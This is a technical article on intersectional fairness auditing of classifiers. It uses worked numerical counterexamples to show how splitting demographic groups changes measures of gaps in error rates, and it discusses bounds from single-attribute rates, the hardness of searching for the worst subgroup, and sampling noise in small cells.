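A legal limit on differences in error rates would also have to specify how to summarise those differences. Splitting groups more finely cannot bring an organisation under a limit on the largest gap in TPR or FPR, but it can bring it under a limit on several other summaries. The counterexamples below use invented numbers and are small enough to check by hand. In each, the classifier's predictions stay the same and only the grouping changes.

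### Comparing women and men within each race

Suppose an employer's classifier shortlists 90% of qualified white applicants and 50% of qualified Black applicants, whatever their sex. Black applicants make up 80% of the qualified women and 20% of the qualified men.

| Shortlisted | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 180 of 200 (90%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Men | 720 of 800 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

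The pattern is the same as for the university with two departments. The TPR gap between women and men is 24 points overall and zero within each race, while the largest gap among the four cells is 40 points.

The 24-point gap comes entirely from race. Qualified women are 60 percentage points more likely than qualified men to be Black, and being Black lowers the chance of being shortlisted by 40 points, so the gap is $0.6\times 0.4=0.24$.

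Whether this counts as Simpson's paradox depends on the definition. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) uses a strict definition, in which one population has the higher average overall but the lower average at every value of some third variable. In the employer's case the difference disappears but does not reverse, so the case meets only a looser definition. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) uses one that requires only that conclusions change with how finely the groups are divided.

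The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Yet according to Fairlearn, only four of its 85 departments showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. Women tended to apply to the departments hardest to get into.

Gaps within strata can also be larger than the overall gap. In Foulds and colleagues' admissions figures, the gender gap is 4.6 points overall but 6.4 points within race 1.

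Comparing people within strata is reasonable, but it shows only whether sex makes a difference among people of the same race. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a criterion built on such comparisons, conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates after controlling for a set of "legitimate" factors. The main dispute is over which factors are legitimate. A university can at least try to defend controlling for department, since applicants choose where to apply, though one might ask why the departments that women prefer have fewer places. The employer has no such defence for controlling for race. Its qualified women do worse than its qualified men because more of the women are Black and the classifier treats Black applicants worse.

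Foulds and colleagues' theorem about university departments also fails because of Simpson's paradox. Their proof divides the top and bottom of a fraction, term by term, by one group's admission rate in each department, which is valid only if that rate is the same in every department.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy, $(\text{TPR}+1-\text{FPR})/2$, is popular when one outcome is rare, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction scores only 50%.

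Take two groups, A and B, each made up of two cells. The classifier predicts "positive" for 90% of the people in cells A1 and B1 and for 10% of those in A2 and B2, regardless of their true outcomes:

| | Positives predicted positive | Negatives predicted positive | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 50% |
| A2 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| All of A | 820 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 82% |
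| B1 | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 50% |
| B2 | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 50% |
| All of B | 180 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 | 18% |

Balanced accuracy differs by 64 points between groups A and B but is the same in all four cells. Within each cell, the classifier does no better than chance. In group A, most of the positives are in the cell it favours, so it looks accurate on the group as a whole. In group B, most of the positives are in the other cell, so it does worse than chance overall.

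The theorem about largest gaps does not cover balanced accuracy, because a group's TPR weights its cells by their positives and its FPR weights them by their negatives. Cell A1 holds 90% of group A's positives but only 10% of its negatives, so it largely determines the group's TPR and has little effect on its FPR. The theorem still holds for each rate separately. For both TPR and FPR, the largest gap is 64 points between the groups and 80 points among the cells.

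A plot of TPR against FPR shows this. If two cells have the same base rate, the merged group lies on the straight line between them. If their base rates differ, it can lie anywhere inside the rectangle with the two cells at opposite corners. A1 is at (0.9, 0.9) and A2 is at (0.1, 0.1), both on the diagonal, where a classifier does no better than chance. Group A is at (0.18, 0.82), close to the rectangle's best corner, and group B is close to its worst.

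So balanced accuracy is safe when the cells within each group have equal base rates. Intersectional cells rarely do.

### AUC

Many audits of scores report the AUC, short for the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. If the "score" is just a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC works out as

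$$\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})+\tfrac12\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR}+(1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big]=\tfrac12(1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}),$$

which is balanced accuracy again. The table above is therefore a counterexample for AUC too.

With AUC there is a further way to see the problem. Splitting a group removes some of the comparisons that went into its AUC, because a positive in one cell no longer competes with a negative in another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out the overall AUC as a weighted sum of the comparisons within groups and those across groups. Applied to group A, the sum has four parts:

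| Positive from | Negative from | Share of all pairs | AUC for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A1 | 9% | 50% |
| A2 | A2 | 9% | 50% |
| A1 | A2 | 81% | 90% |
| A2 | A1 | 1% | 10% |

In total, 82% of the pairs have members in different cells, and an audit of the cells alone would leave out all of them.

A score can also rank people better within each cell than across the merged group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks people perfectly within each cell but places different cells on different parts of the scale. For example, with two cells of equal size and base rates of 50%, negatives might score 4 and positives 5 in one cell, while negatives score 8 and positives 9 in the other. The AUC is 100% in each cell but 75% for the merged group, because positives with a 5 rank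 below negatives with an 8. For $K$ such cells the merged AUC is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2K}$, which falls to 55% with ten cells.

In another group, both cells use the scores 4 and 5, so its AUC is 100% before and after splitting. The AUC gap between this group and the first is 25 points, but the gap among the four cells is zero. Yet a lender who approved everyone with a score above 6 would approve all of one cell and nobody in the other three. Equal AUCs, even perfect ones, are therefore not evidence of equal opportunity at a common threshold. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) cautions against comparing groups by AUC for the related reason that this ignores how one group's positives rank against other groups' negatives.

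Effects like these also occur outside invented examples, though not everywhere. Movahhedrad and his colleagues tested whether a score that beats another within every group also beats it on every mixture of the groups. They compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty about its answers, using four sets of questions. In 239 pairs of methods, one had the higher AUC on all four sets, but in 66 of those pairs some mixture of the sets reversed the order. Rescaling each method's scores to have the same distribution in every set removed all 66 reversals, which suggests that mismatched scales caused them. The number of reversals that held up also depended on how the researchers marked answers as correct. In a second test, on distorted photographs, 15 comparisons had a consistent winner across four families of distortion, and no mixture of the families reversed any of them.

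Rescaling changes how members of different groups rank against each other. If the groups really differ in risk, it can remove information about that difference.

*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes measures that have a value for each person, such as the squared error of a prediction, from measures such as AUC, which are computed from pairs of people. When a measure has a value for each person, a group's average is a weighted average of its cells' averages, so splitting groups cannot shrink the largest gap in mean squared error either.

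### Averaging the differences in TPR and FPR

An auditor of equalised odds may want one figure for each pair of groups. A common choice is the average of the absolute differences in TPR and FPR. The auditor then reports the pair with the largest average.

Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 10% |
| Q | 90% | 50% |
| R | 50% | 90% |

P and Q differ by 80 points in FPR and 40 in TPR, while P and R differ by 40 in FPR and 80 in TPR, so the average difference for each pair is 60 points. Q and R differ by 40 points in both rates, so the largest average is 60.

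If Q, with 900 negatives and 100 positives, is merged with R, with 100 negatives and 900 positives, the merged FPR is $0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.5=0.86$ and the merged TPR is $0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.9=0.86$. The merged group differs from P by 76 points in both rates, so splitting it back into Q and R would lower the figure from 76 to 60.

Q has the high FPR and most of the negatives, while R has the high TPR and most of the positives. The merged group's FPR is therefore close to Q's and its TPR is close to R's. Taken together, its two rates are further from P's than those of either Q or R.

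The problem comes from the order of the two steps. If the auditor first finds the largest TPR gap and the largest FPR gap over all the groups, and then averages them, the result is 80 points for the three cells and 76 after merging, so splitting no longer shrinks the gap. This works even though the largest TPR gap is between P and R and the largest FPR gap is between P and Q. Fairlearn's equalised odds difference avoids the problem for the same reason.

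### Comparing each group with everyone else

Four cells have equal numbers of qualified applicants, and their TPRs are 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%. If the two cells with 100% form one group and the two with 0% form another, each group's TPR differs from everyone else's by 100 points.

The split changes who counts as "everyone else". A cell with a TPR of 100% is now compared with one cell at 100% and two at 0%, which average 33%, so the difference is 67 points. A cell at 0% is compared with two cells at 100% and one at 0%, which average 67%, so the difference is also 67 points. The largest difference has fallen by a third, even though nobody's treatment has changed.

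The gap shrinks because this measure equals a group's distance from the overall rate divided by $1-s_g$, where $s_g$ is the group's share of the people who count towards the rate. Every group and cell here is 50 points from the overall TPR of 50%. The divisor is one half for the two large groups and three quarters for the four cells.

The figure can fall only so far. When a group splits, at least one of its parts is as far from the overall rate as the whole group was, so the new figure is at least $1-s_g$ times the old one, where $g$ is the group that had the largest difference. If $g$ contained half of the qualified applicants, splitting it can at most halve the figure. If it contained 5% of them, the figure can fall by at most 5%, which an auditor could reasonably ignore.

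The training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses this comparison. It measures the difference in TPR between each subgroup and the rest of the population, subtracts the part that sampling error could explain, and takes the unweighted average over subgroups. In the four-cell example, with samples large enough to make sampling error negligible, that average would fall from 100 points to 67. The measure is therefore unsuitable for comparing audits that split people differently, though it can still be used to compare two classifiers on a fixed list of subgroups, which is its main use in the paper.

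### Size weights and plain averages

Kearns and colleagues' measure can also fall when groups are split. It is the largest product of a group's size and its distance from the overall rate. In the employer example, the overall TPR is 70%. With sizes as shares of the qualified applicants, the measure is 0.06 by sex ($0.5\times 0.12$), 0.10 by race ($0.5\times 0.20$) and 0.08 by cell ($0.4\times 0.20$). Splitting the race groups into cells therefore lowers the measure, although splitting the sex groups into cells raises it.

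Foulds and colleagues found falls of this kind in real data, using the version of the measure for shares of positive outcomes:

| Data | Groups | Size-weighted measure | Ratio form, $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | gender | 0.0656 | 0.93 |
| COMPAS | gender and race | 0.0604 | 1.32 |
| Adult | gender | 0.0434 | 1.03 |
| Adult | gender and nationality | 0.0431 | 1.15 |
| Adult | gender and race | 0.0451 | 1.75 |

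These decreases are small, but in principle they can be much larger, because splitting a group into $k$ equal parts with the same rate divides its product by $k$. A company facing a limit on this measure could meet it by splitting its groups finely enough.

The company cannot lower its largest gap by splitting groups if it has to keep the original groups on the list. Kearns and colleagues define their measure over a collection of groups, which can include women and Black people alongside Black women, and adding groups to a collection cannot lower its largest value. Keeping the original groups also works when each group is compared with everyone else.

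Plain averages over groups have a different weakness. Suppose 500 qualified applicants are under 40 and have a TPR of 90%, and 500 are 40 or over and have a TPR of 50%. Both are 20 points from the overall 70%. Now split them by disability:

| | Qualified | TPR | Distance from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, not disabled | 400 | 95% | 25 points |
| Under 40, disabled | 100 | 70% | 0 |
| 40 or over, not disabled | 400 | 45% | 25 points |
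| 40 or over, disabled | 100 | 70% | 0 |

The average distance falls from 20 points to 12.5 because two small cells near the middle count as much as two large ones at the extremes. The unweighted variance of the rates also falls, from 0.04 to about 0.031, but the largest gap grows from 40 points to 50.

Filippi and colleagues use a plain variance, but they avoid this problem by first drawing equal numbers of people from every cell. Their final measure divides the observed variance by the variance that chance alone would produce. This ratio can still fall when groups are split. In one simulation, they gave 100 of 1,024 cells a success rate of 10%, another 100 a rate of 90% and the rest a rate of 50%. The ratio was about 397 for groups defined by one attribute and about 13 for the cells. Chance variation is much smaller in large groups, so real differences stand out more there. The ratio measures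 the strength of the evidence for a gap rather than the gap's size.

### Why the weighted variance cannot fall

Weighting each group's squared distance by its share of the people who count towards the rate removes the problem. The weighted variance between groups is

$$V=\sum_g s_g\,(r_g-r)^2 ,$$

where $r_g$ is the group's rate and $r$ the overall rate. Suppose a group $G$ splits into parts $h$. For each part, write $r_h-r$ as $(r_h-r_G)+(r_G-r)$ and square it. Summing over the parts with their weights gives

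$$\sum_{h} s_h(r_h-r)^2=s_G(r_G-r)^2+\sum_{h} s_h(r_h-r_G)^2 .$$

The cross terms drop out because the parts' rates average to $r_G$. The first term on the right is what $G$ contributed before the split. The second is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative and is zero only if all the parts have the same rate.

In the disability example, $V$ rises from 0.04 to 0.05. In the employer example, $V$ is 0.0144 by sex, 0.04 by race and 0.04 by race-and-sex cell. Splitting the race groups by sex leaves $V$ unchanged because sex makes no difference to applicants of the same race.

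Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, prove a more general version, using indices that economists developed to measure income inequality. They assign every person a benefit, such as 1 for a qualified applicant whom the classifier selects and 0 for one whom it rejects. The inequality among individuals divides into a part between groups and a part within them. The total is fixed for a given classifier, so splitting groups can only move inequality from the "within" part to the "between" part. When every person is in a separate group, all of the inequality is between groups.

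For a TPR, the total variance is $r(1-r)$. In the employer example, this is $0.7\times 0.3=0.21$. Differences between the sexes account for about 7% of this variance, and differences between the cells account for about 19%. The remaining 81% is variation within cells, because the classifier shortlists only some of the qualified applicants of the same race and sex.

The index that Speicher and colleagues use in their experiments is the variance divided by twice the square of the average benefit. Splitting groups does not change the average, so the guarantee still holds. But dividing by the average can affect comparisons between classifiers. In their example, two groups have 70% and 30% of the negatives. One classifier has FPRs of 80% and 60% in these groups, and its index is 0.06. The other has FPRs of 60% and 80%, and its index is 0.04. $V$ is 0.0084 for both, so the whole difference comes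 from dividing by the average benefit, although Speicher and colleagues present it as the effect of taking group sizes into account. They define benefit as the share of negatives that the classifier gets right (26% and 34%). If they had counted false positives instead, the ranking would have reversed.

The argument for the variance still holds if squaring is replaced by any other convex function, meaning one whose value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Splitting groups therefore cannot lower the weighted average distance from the overall rate or the mutual information that Monnier and colleagues use. However, all of these measures give small groups little weight. The largest gap or the largest distance from the overall rate is a better choice for an auditor who wants a measure that finer splitting cannot lower and that a small group can still change.

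### Which summaries can shrink

The upper rows of this table split the employer example's two sexes into four cells, except for the row that combines TPR and FPR, which uses cells P, Q and R. The guarantees in those rows assume that the auditor uses the raw rates and includes every cell. They can fail if the auditor smooths the rates or drops small cells.

| Summary | When groups split | Example, before and after |
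|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in TPR, FPR, precision, accuracy or F1 | stays the same or grows | 24 points → 40 |
| Ratio of the highest rate to the lowest | stays the same or grows | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| Largest TPR gap and largest FPR gap, found separately, then averaged | stays the same or grows | 76 points → 80 |
| Largest distance from the overall rate | stays the same or grows | 12 points → 20 |
| Weighted average distance from the overall rate | stays the same or grows | 12 points → 20 |
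| Weighted variance between groups | stays the same or grows | 0.014 → 0.040 |
| Mutual information | stays the same or grows | 0.035 → 0.102 |
| Gap between the sexes within each race | can do either | 24 points → 0 |
| Largest gap in balanced accuracy or AUC | can do either | 64 points → 0 |
| TPR and FPR differences, averaged for each pair, then the largest | can do either | 76 points → 60 |
| Largest difference from everyone else | can do either | 100 points → 67 |
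| Largest size-weighted distance, cells replacing larger groups | can do either | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| Plain average distance from the overall rate | can do either | 20 points → 12.5 |
| Plain variance of the groups' rates | can do either | 0.040 → 0.031 |

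## What equality between large groups leaves open

If the true positive rate (TPR) is the same in every intersectional subgroup, it is also the same in every larger group made up of those subgroups, but the reverse is not true. A classifier can have the same TPR for women and men, and for Black and white people, while its TPR for Black women is half its TPR for white women.

### Unequal cells that average out

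Suppose a lender has 100 creditworthy applicants in each of four cells:

| Approved | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Men | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

An auditor who compares only the sexes or only the races finds no gap, but the gap among the sex-by-race cells is 40 points. This pattern is called "fairness gerrymandering", though Kearns and colleagues note that it can arise by accident as well as by design. In their more extreme example, a classifier gives a positive prediction to every Black man and every white woman and to nobody else, so each sex and each race has a positive prediction rate of 50% while every cell has a rate of 0% or 100%.

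*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) uses the same pattern to illustrate *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge feared that protected classes would multiply. In the illustration, which does not use the company's real figures, an employer hires 50 Black men and 50 white women and looks even-handed on both race and sex.

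Equal TPRs by sex and by race make the lender's decision independent of each attribute among creditworthy applicants, but not of the two jointly. Knowing only a creditworthy applicant's sex, or only their race, doesn't improve on an estimate of 60% for their chance of approval, but knowing both does. Ten binary attributes form 1,024 subgroups. Equalising TPRs on each attribute separately imposes 10 equations on the subgroups' TPRs, while equalising them across all subgroups imposes 1,023.

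Checking pairs of attributes can also miss differences between smaller subgroups. For example, suppose three attributes, each coded 0 or 1, define eight cells of equal size. The TPR is 80% in cells where the three digits add up to an even number and 40% where they add up to an odd one. Any group defined by only one or two of the attributes contains as many even cells as odd ones, so its TPR is 60%. The differences appear only when all three attributes are combined. Researchers still often report results for single attributes only. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) does this for the TPR and acknowledges that closing every such gap doesn't limit the gap between combinations of attributes.

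The cells need not be equal in size. The employer used earlier to prove that the largest gap cannot shrink had 300 qualified applicants, in very unequal cells. Here is a different set of decisions about the same people:

| | Qualified | Shortlisted | TPR | Compared with a 60% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% | 12 fewer |
| White women | 80 | 60 | 75% | 12 more |
| Black men | 40 | 36 | 90% | 12 more |
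| White men | 160 | 84 | 52.5% | 12 fewer |

Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants all have a TPR of exactly 60%, but the employer has shortlisted no Black women. To keep women at 60%, the employer must offset a shortfall of 12 Black women by shortlisting 12 extra white women. To keep Black applicants at 60%, it needs 12 extra Black men, and it must then shortlist 12 fewer white men. With two binary attributes and equal single-attribute rates, all four cells always differ from the shared rate by the same number of people. Twelve people are 7.5 points of the TPR for white men and 60 points for Black women, so the smallest cell's TPR is always furthest from the shared rate.

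### How far a hidden cell can stray

Let $T$ be a group's TPR and $w$ the share of its positives who belong to some cell. If the cell's TPR is $r$ and everyone else in the group has a TPR of $q$, then $T=wr+(1-w)q$. The cell's rate is lowest when $q=1$ and highest when $q=0$, so

$$\frac{T-1+w}{w}\ \le\ r\ \le\ \frac{T}{w},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. For two values of $T$ the ranges are:

| Cell's share of the group's positives | Cell's TPR if $T=60\%$ | Cell's TPR if $T=95\%$ |
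|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% to 75% | 94% to 100% |
| 50% | 20% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| 10% | anything | 50% to 100% |
| 5% | anything | anything |

A group's TPR $T$ doesn't limit a cell's TPR when the cell's share $w$ of the group's positives is no larger than either $T$ or $1-T$. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 95% for the group could still miss every positive in a cell that contains 5% of the group's positives.

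These are the limits of what is possible, and some are more plausible than others. A cell with half the positives can have a TPR of 20% only if everyone else has a TPR of 100%, which few classifiers achieve. But a cell with a tenth of the positives can have a TPR of zero if everyone else has a TPR of 67%, which would not look odd.

The same formula works for the FPR, using shares of negatives. Where the FPR is low, the upper limit matters most. In the National Physical Laboratory's face-search test, about 54% of the Black volunteers were women and the FPR for Black people was 5.5% at a threshold of 0.8, so the FPR for Black women could be at most 10.2%. It was 9.9%, so the difference between Black women and Black people overall was almost as large as it could be.

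A cell belongs to several larger groups and has to satisfy the limits from all of them. Suppose $T$ is 60%, and Black women supply 10% of the positives among women and 80% of the positives among Black people. The first share places no limit on their TPR, but the second keeps it between 50% and 75%.

### When single-attribute rates are enough

To narrow these ranges, an auditor has to know how the attributes are related. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, found conditions under which the single-attribute rates determine the rates in the cells. They state their results for shares of predictions regardless of the true outcome, and note that the same arguments cover equal opportunity when restricted to people whose true outcome is positive. Restricting them to people whose true outcome is negative covers the FPR.

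For the TPR, the attributes have to be independent among all the positives and also among the true positives. By Bayes' rule, a cell's TPR divided by the overall TPR equals the cell's share of the true positives divided by its share of the positives. Under the two conditions both shares are products, with one factor per attribute, and so

$$\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{cell}}}{\text{TPR}}=\prod_{k}\frac{\text{TPR}_{k}}{\text{TPR}},$$

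where $\text{TPR}_k$ is the rate for everyone who shares the cell's value on attribute $k$. If every single-attribute gap is zero, every cell then has the overall rate.

Small gaps, however, compound across attributes. Suppose the overall TPR is 60% and each of ten attributes divides the positives into two equal halves with TPRs of 57% and 63%, a gap of only six points. Under the two conditions, the TPR is 36% in the cell on the worse side of all ten attributes and 98% in the cell on the better side of all ten.

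The crossed example fails the condition on true positives. Sex and race are independent among the 400 creditworthy applicants, with a quarter in each subgroup, but not among the 240 whom the lender approved, where Black women make up a sixth. Molina and Loiseau give a similar counterexample, with subgroup rates of 25% and 75%, to show that independence of the attributes is not enough unless they are also independent given the prediction.

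Their main theorem covers every possible prediction, so it also requires the attributes to be independent among people who receive a negative prediction. They call these conditions too strong to expect in practice. With a yes-or-no classifier, if two attributes are independent overall and within each prediction, at most one of them can be related to the prediction. The version above avoids this restriction because it covers only positive predictions.

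#### A bound for most pairs of people

When the conditions fail, Molina and Loiseau offer a weaker guarantee. Pick a prediction at random, and then pick two people who received it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rates at which their cells receive that prediction differ by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, where

$$\epsilon=\frac{2\sqrt2\,s}{\sqrt{\delta}}+\epsilon_{\text{sum}} .$$

The last term is the sum of the single-attribute gaps, each measured as a log ratio. The quantity $s$ measures how far the attributes are from independence. It is based on the logarithm of the ratio between each cell's actual share and the share expected under independence. The standard deviation of this logarithm over people is $\sigma$ overall and $\sigma_y$ within predictions. Then $s=(\sigma^{2/3}+\sigma_y^{2/3})^{3/2}$, which is zero when the conditions hold. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality,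 which limits how often any quantity can be far from its mean.

The probability here is a share of pairs of people, not a level of confidence in the data. With $\delta=0.1$, the guarantee can fail to hold for a tenth of all pairs, so it could entirely exclude a cell with less than about 5% of the people. Molina and Loiseau defend the relaxation by arguing that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent. Anyone who objects to weighting gaps by group size will object to this too.

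The bound is also loose. In the crossed example, $\epsilon_{\text{sum}}$, the sum of the single-attribute gaps, is zero and $s$ is about 0.39. At $\delta=0.1$ the formula multiplies $s$ by 8.9, which gives an $\epsilon$ of 3.5 and allows rates to differ by a factor of 34. The largest true ratio is 3, between refusal rates of 60% and 20%. Using $\epsilon_{\text{sum}}$ alone would suggest no difference, so neither figure would help an auditor much.

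#### Choosing which attributes to combine

Molina and Loiseau's more practical idea is to combine some attributes and treat the resulting blocks as if they were independent. An auditor with too little data to cross sex, race, age and disability might still have enough to cross sex with race, and age with disability. The estimate of the overall gap is then the sum of the gaps for the two blocks. Trying every way of dividing up the attributes would take too long, so they use a greedy procedure:

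1. Start with each attribute in a block of its own.
2. Consider every merger of two blocks for which the data contain enough people with each combination of values and each prediction.
3. Carry out the merger that gives the smallest $s$.
4. Repeat until no merger has enough data.

In the crossed example, the procedure would merge sex with race and find the gap exactly. As the sample grows, all the attributes end up in one block, so the estimate converges to the true gap.

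Molina and Loiseau tested this on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census, with a classifier that predicted poverty. The dataset was large enough for them to compute the true gap for 12 different sets of eight attributes. They then drew samples of 100 to 2,000 people, 20 times at each size, and compared the estimates with the true gaps. The usual alternative is to smooth each cell's rate by adding a small invented count to the cell. At 2,000 people, the smoothed estimate barely changed from one set of attributes to another, even though the true gap did, because the invented counts largely determined the estimate. The sum of single-attribute gaps was reasonably close to the true gap on average, and combining attributes improved the estimate. The probabilistic bounds stayed far above the true values, as Molina and Loiseau acknowledge.

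These experiments measured shares of predictions, not TPRs. A TPR counts only the positives in a sample, and attributes that are nearly independent in the population may not be independent among the positives. The method also failed on randomly generated distributions with ten attributes, where the single-attribute gaps were close to zero whatever the true gap, so their sum gave no indication of its size. Molina and Loiseau also cite experiments by Kearns and his co-authors, using size-weighted gaps, that found no dependable link between single-attribute and intersectional unfairness. The two were sometimes equal, sometimes correlated and sometimes unrelated.

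### Searching for the worst subgroup

If single-attribute rates can't show whether subgroups are treated fairly, the auditor has to examine the subgroups directly. Listing the occupied subgroups is easy even with many attributes, because 32,000 people can fall into at most 32,000 of them. But most of those subgroups would contain one or two people, so their error rates would largely reflect chance. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) adds that when subgroups are this sparse, apparent fairness across them doesn't guarantee fairness even for the larger groups on new data.

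An auditor therefore wants to find the worst group that is still reasonably large. The group's definition may fix any few of the attributes and leave the rest open. Forty binary attributes make $3^{40}$ such groups, about 12 billion billion. Can the auditor find the worst one without checking them all?

Kearns and colleagues showed that the question is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, an old problem in machine learning theory. In *agnostic learning*, a program receives labelled examples and a family of simple rules, and has to find a rule that predicts the labels about as well as the best rule in the family. "Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any rule fits perfectly. In the *weak* version, if some rule in the family beats a coin toss by a given margin, the program only has to find a rule that beats a coin toss by some smaller margin.

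To turn auditing into learning, take the classifier's decision as the label and let the rules use only protected attributes. A group that the classifier treats unusually then supplies a rule for guessing its decisions. Suppose a lender approves 25% of creditworthy Black women and white men, and 75% of creditworthy white women and Black men, with four cells of equal size. The rule "refused if a Black woman, approved otherwise" is right 62.5% of the time. An identity in the paper by Hsu and colleagues implies that, whenever the lender approves half of the people who count,

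$$\left\lvert \text{accuracy of the rule}-\tfrac12\right\rvert = 2\,s_g\,\lvert r_g-r\rvert ,$$

where $s_g$ is the group's share of those people, $r_g$ its rate and $r$ the overall rate. Here $2\times 0.25\times 0.25$ is 0.125, as it should be. The group with the largest size-weighted gap is therefore the one that gives the most accurate rule, or the most inaccurate one, which becomes accurate when reversed.

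Kearns and colleagues proved the equivalence in both directions for demographic parity, and extended it to the FPR by using only the negative examples. Using only the positive examples extends it to the TPR in the same way.

Agnostic learning is computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues' theorem covers groups that fix some attributes and leave others open, and groups made up of everyone whose weighted score on the attributes is above a cut-off. For both kinds, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations on which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

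That applies to the worst case, and auditing real populations might be easier. Hsu and colleagues studied a very well-behaved population, in which the attributes are continuous and follow independent normal distributions. For groups defined by a weighted score with any cut-off, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, or even tell whether an unfairly treated group exists. The proof uses a cryptographic problem called Learning With Errors to build a population whose data may or may not depend on a hidden direction. An algorithm that reliably detected the unfairly treated group would also detect the hidden direction and so solve the problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

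They did find an efficient method that gets within any fixed margin of the worst group for scores with a cut-off of zero, where every group contains exactly half the population. Huang and Juba (2026) then showed in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that this method cannot be improved much if the same puzzle is hard. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a margin as small as $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ with $d$ attributes, for any positive $c$.

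#### Why heuristics still find unfair groups

Agnostic learning is hard in theory, but people routinely train useful classifiers with methods such as logistic regression. Kearns and colleagues point out that their equivalence between learning and auditing holds for each population separately, so a method that learns well on a particular dataset will also audit it well.

They tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, with a classifier that predicted which ones had high rates of violent crime. Groups were defined by weighted scores of 18 attributes, mostly about race, and the auditor searched for the worst group by linear regression on the low-crime communities. For the most accurate classifiers they trained, with an error rate of about 12%, the search found a group with a size-weighted FPR gap of about 0.025. If the group's low-crime members made up a tenth of all communities, its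 FPR would differ from the overall rate by 25 percentage points.

When a heuristic search finds an unfair group, anyone can confirm the result by computing the group's error rate directly, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that none exists. Hsu and colleagues stress that regression comes with no guarantee, and it fails in the crossed example. A linear regression of the lender's decisions on sex and race gives both attributes a coefficient of zero, because neither is related to the decision by itself. The search would therefore report no unfair group, although this is the kind of case it is needed for. Adding a term for the combination of sex and race would fix this, but with many attributes there are again too many possible combinations to check.

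The alternative is an exact search. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) formulate the search for the worst group as an optimisation problem over yes-or-no choices, such as whether the group's definition includes "woman". General-purpose solvers can then rule out large batches of groups without examining each one. The running time can still grow very quickly in the worst case, which they accept because the hardness theorem implies that no method is always fast. They report that their search found unfair groups better than earlier methods did.

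Hsu and colleagues had warned two years earlier that commercial solvers are fast partly because they use rounding and shortcuts that can discard a valid answer. A solver may therefore be wrong when it reports that no worse group exists, but an auditor can check the rate of any group it returns by counting.

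## Estimating error rates in small subgroups

An auditor can find a subgroup's exact error rate in their data by counting. But the data are usually a sample, and in a small subgroup the rate in the sample can be far from the rate in the population.

Only the positives in a subgroup count towards its TPR, so the sample is smaller than the subgroup. One experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used a tenth of the Adult census data and groups defined by up to four attributes. The average group had 20 people, of whom 5 were positive. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports how the size of the smallest group in the same dataset falls as attributes are added. With gender alone, the smallest group had 9,216 people. Splitting by nationality as well (American or other) cut the minimum to 963, and adding race cut it to 5.

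### How noise alone widens the gap

Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 0.8 in every subgroup, and an auditor has a sample of 1,600 positives that divides evenly among the cells. The true gap is zero however finely the auditor splits. The expected gap in the sample follows in a few steps:

1. With $k$ cells, each cell has $n=1600/k$ positives.
2. A cell's observed TPR varies around 0.8 with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/n}=0.4/\sqrt n$.
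3. If $n$ is fairly large, this variation is roughly normal, so the observed TPRs behave like $k$ independent draws from one normal distribution.
4. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of $k$ such draws is a known multiple of the standard error.

| Cells | Positives in each | Standard error | Multiple | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0.014 | 1.13 | 0.016 |
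| 4 | 400 | 0.020 | 2.06 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.040 | 3.53 | 0.141 |
| 64 | 25 | 0.080 | 4.69 | 0.375 |

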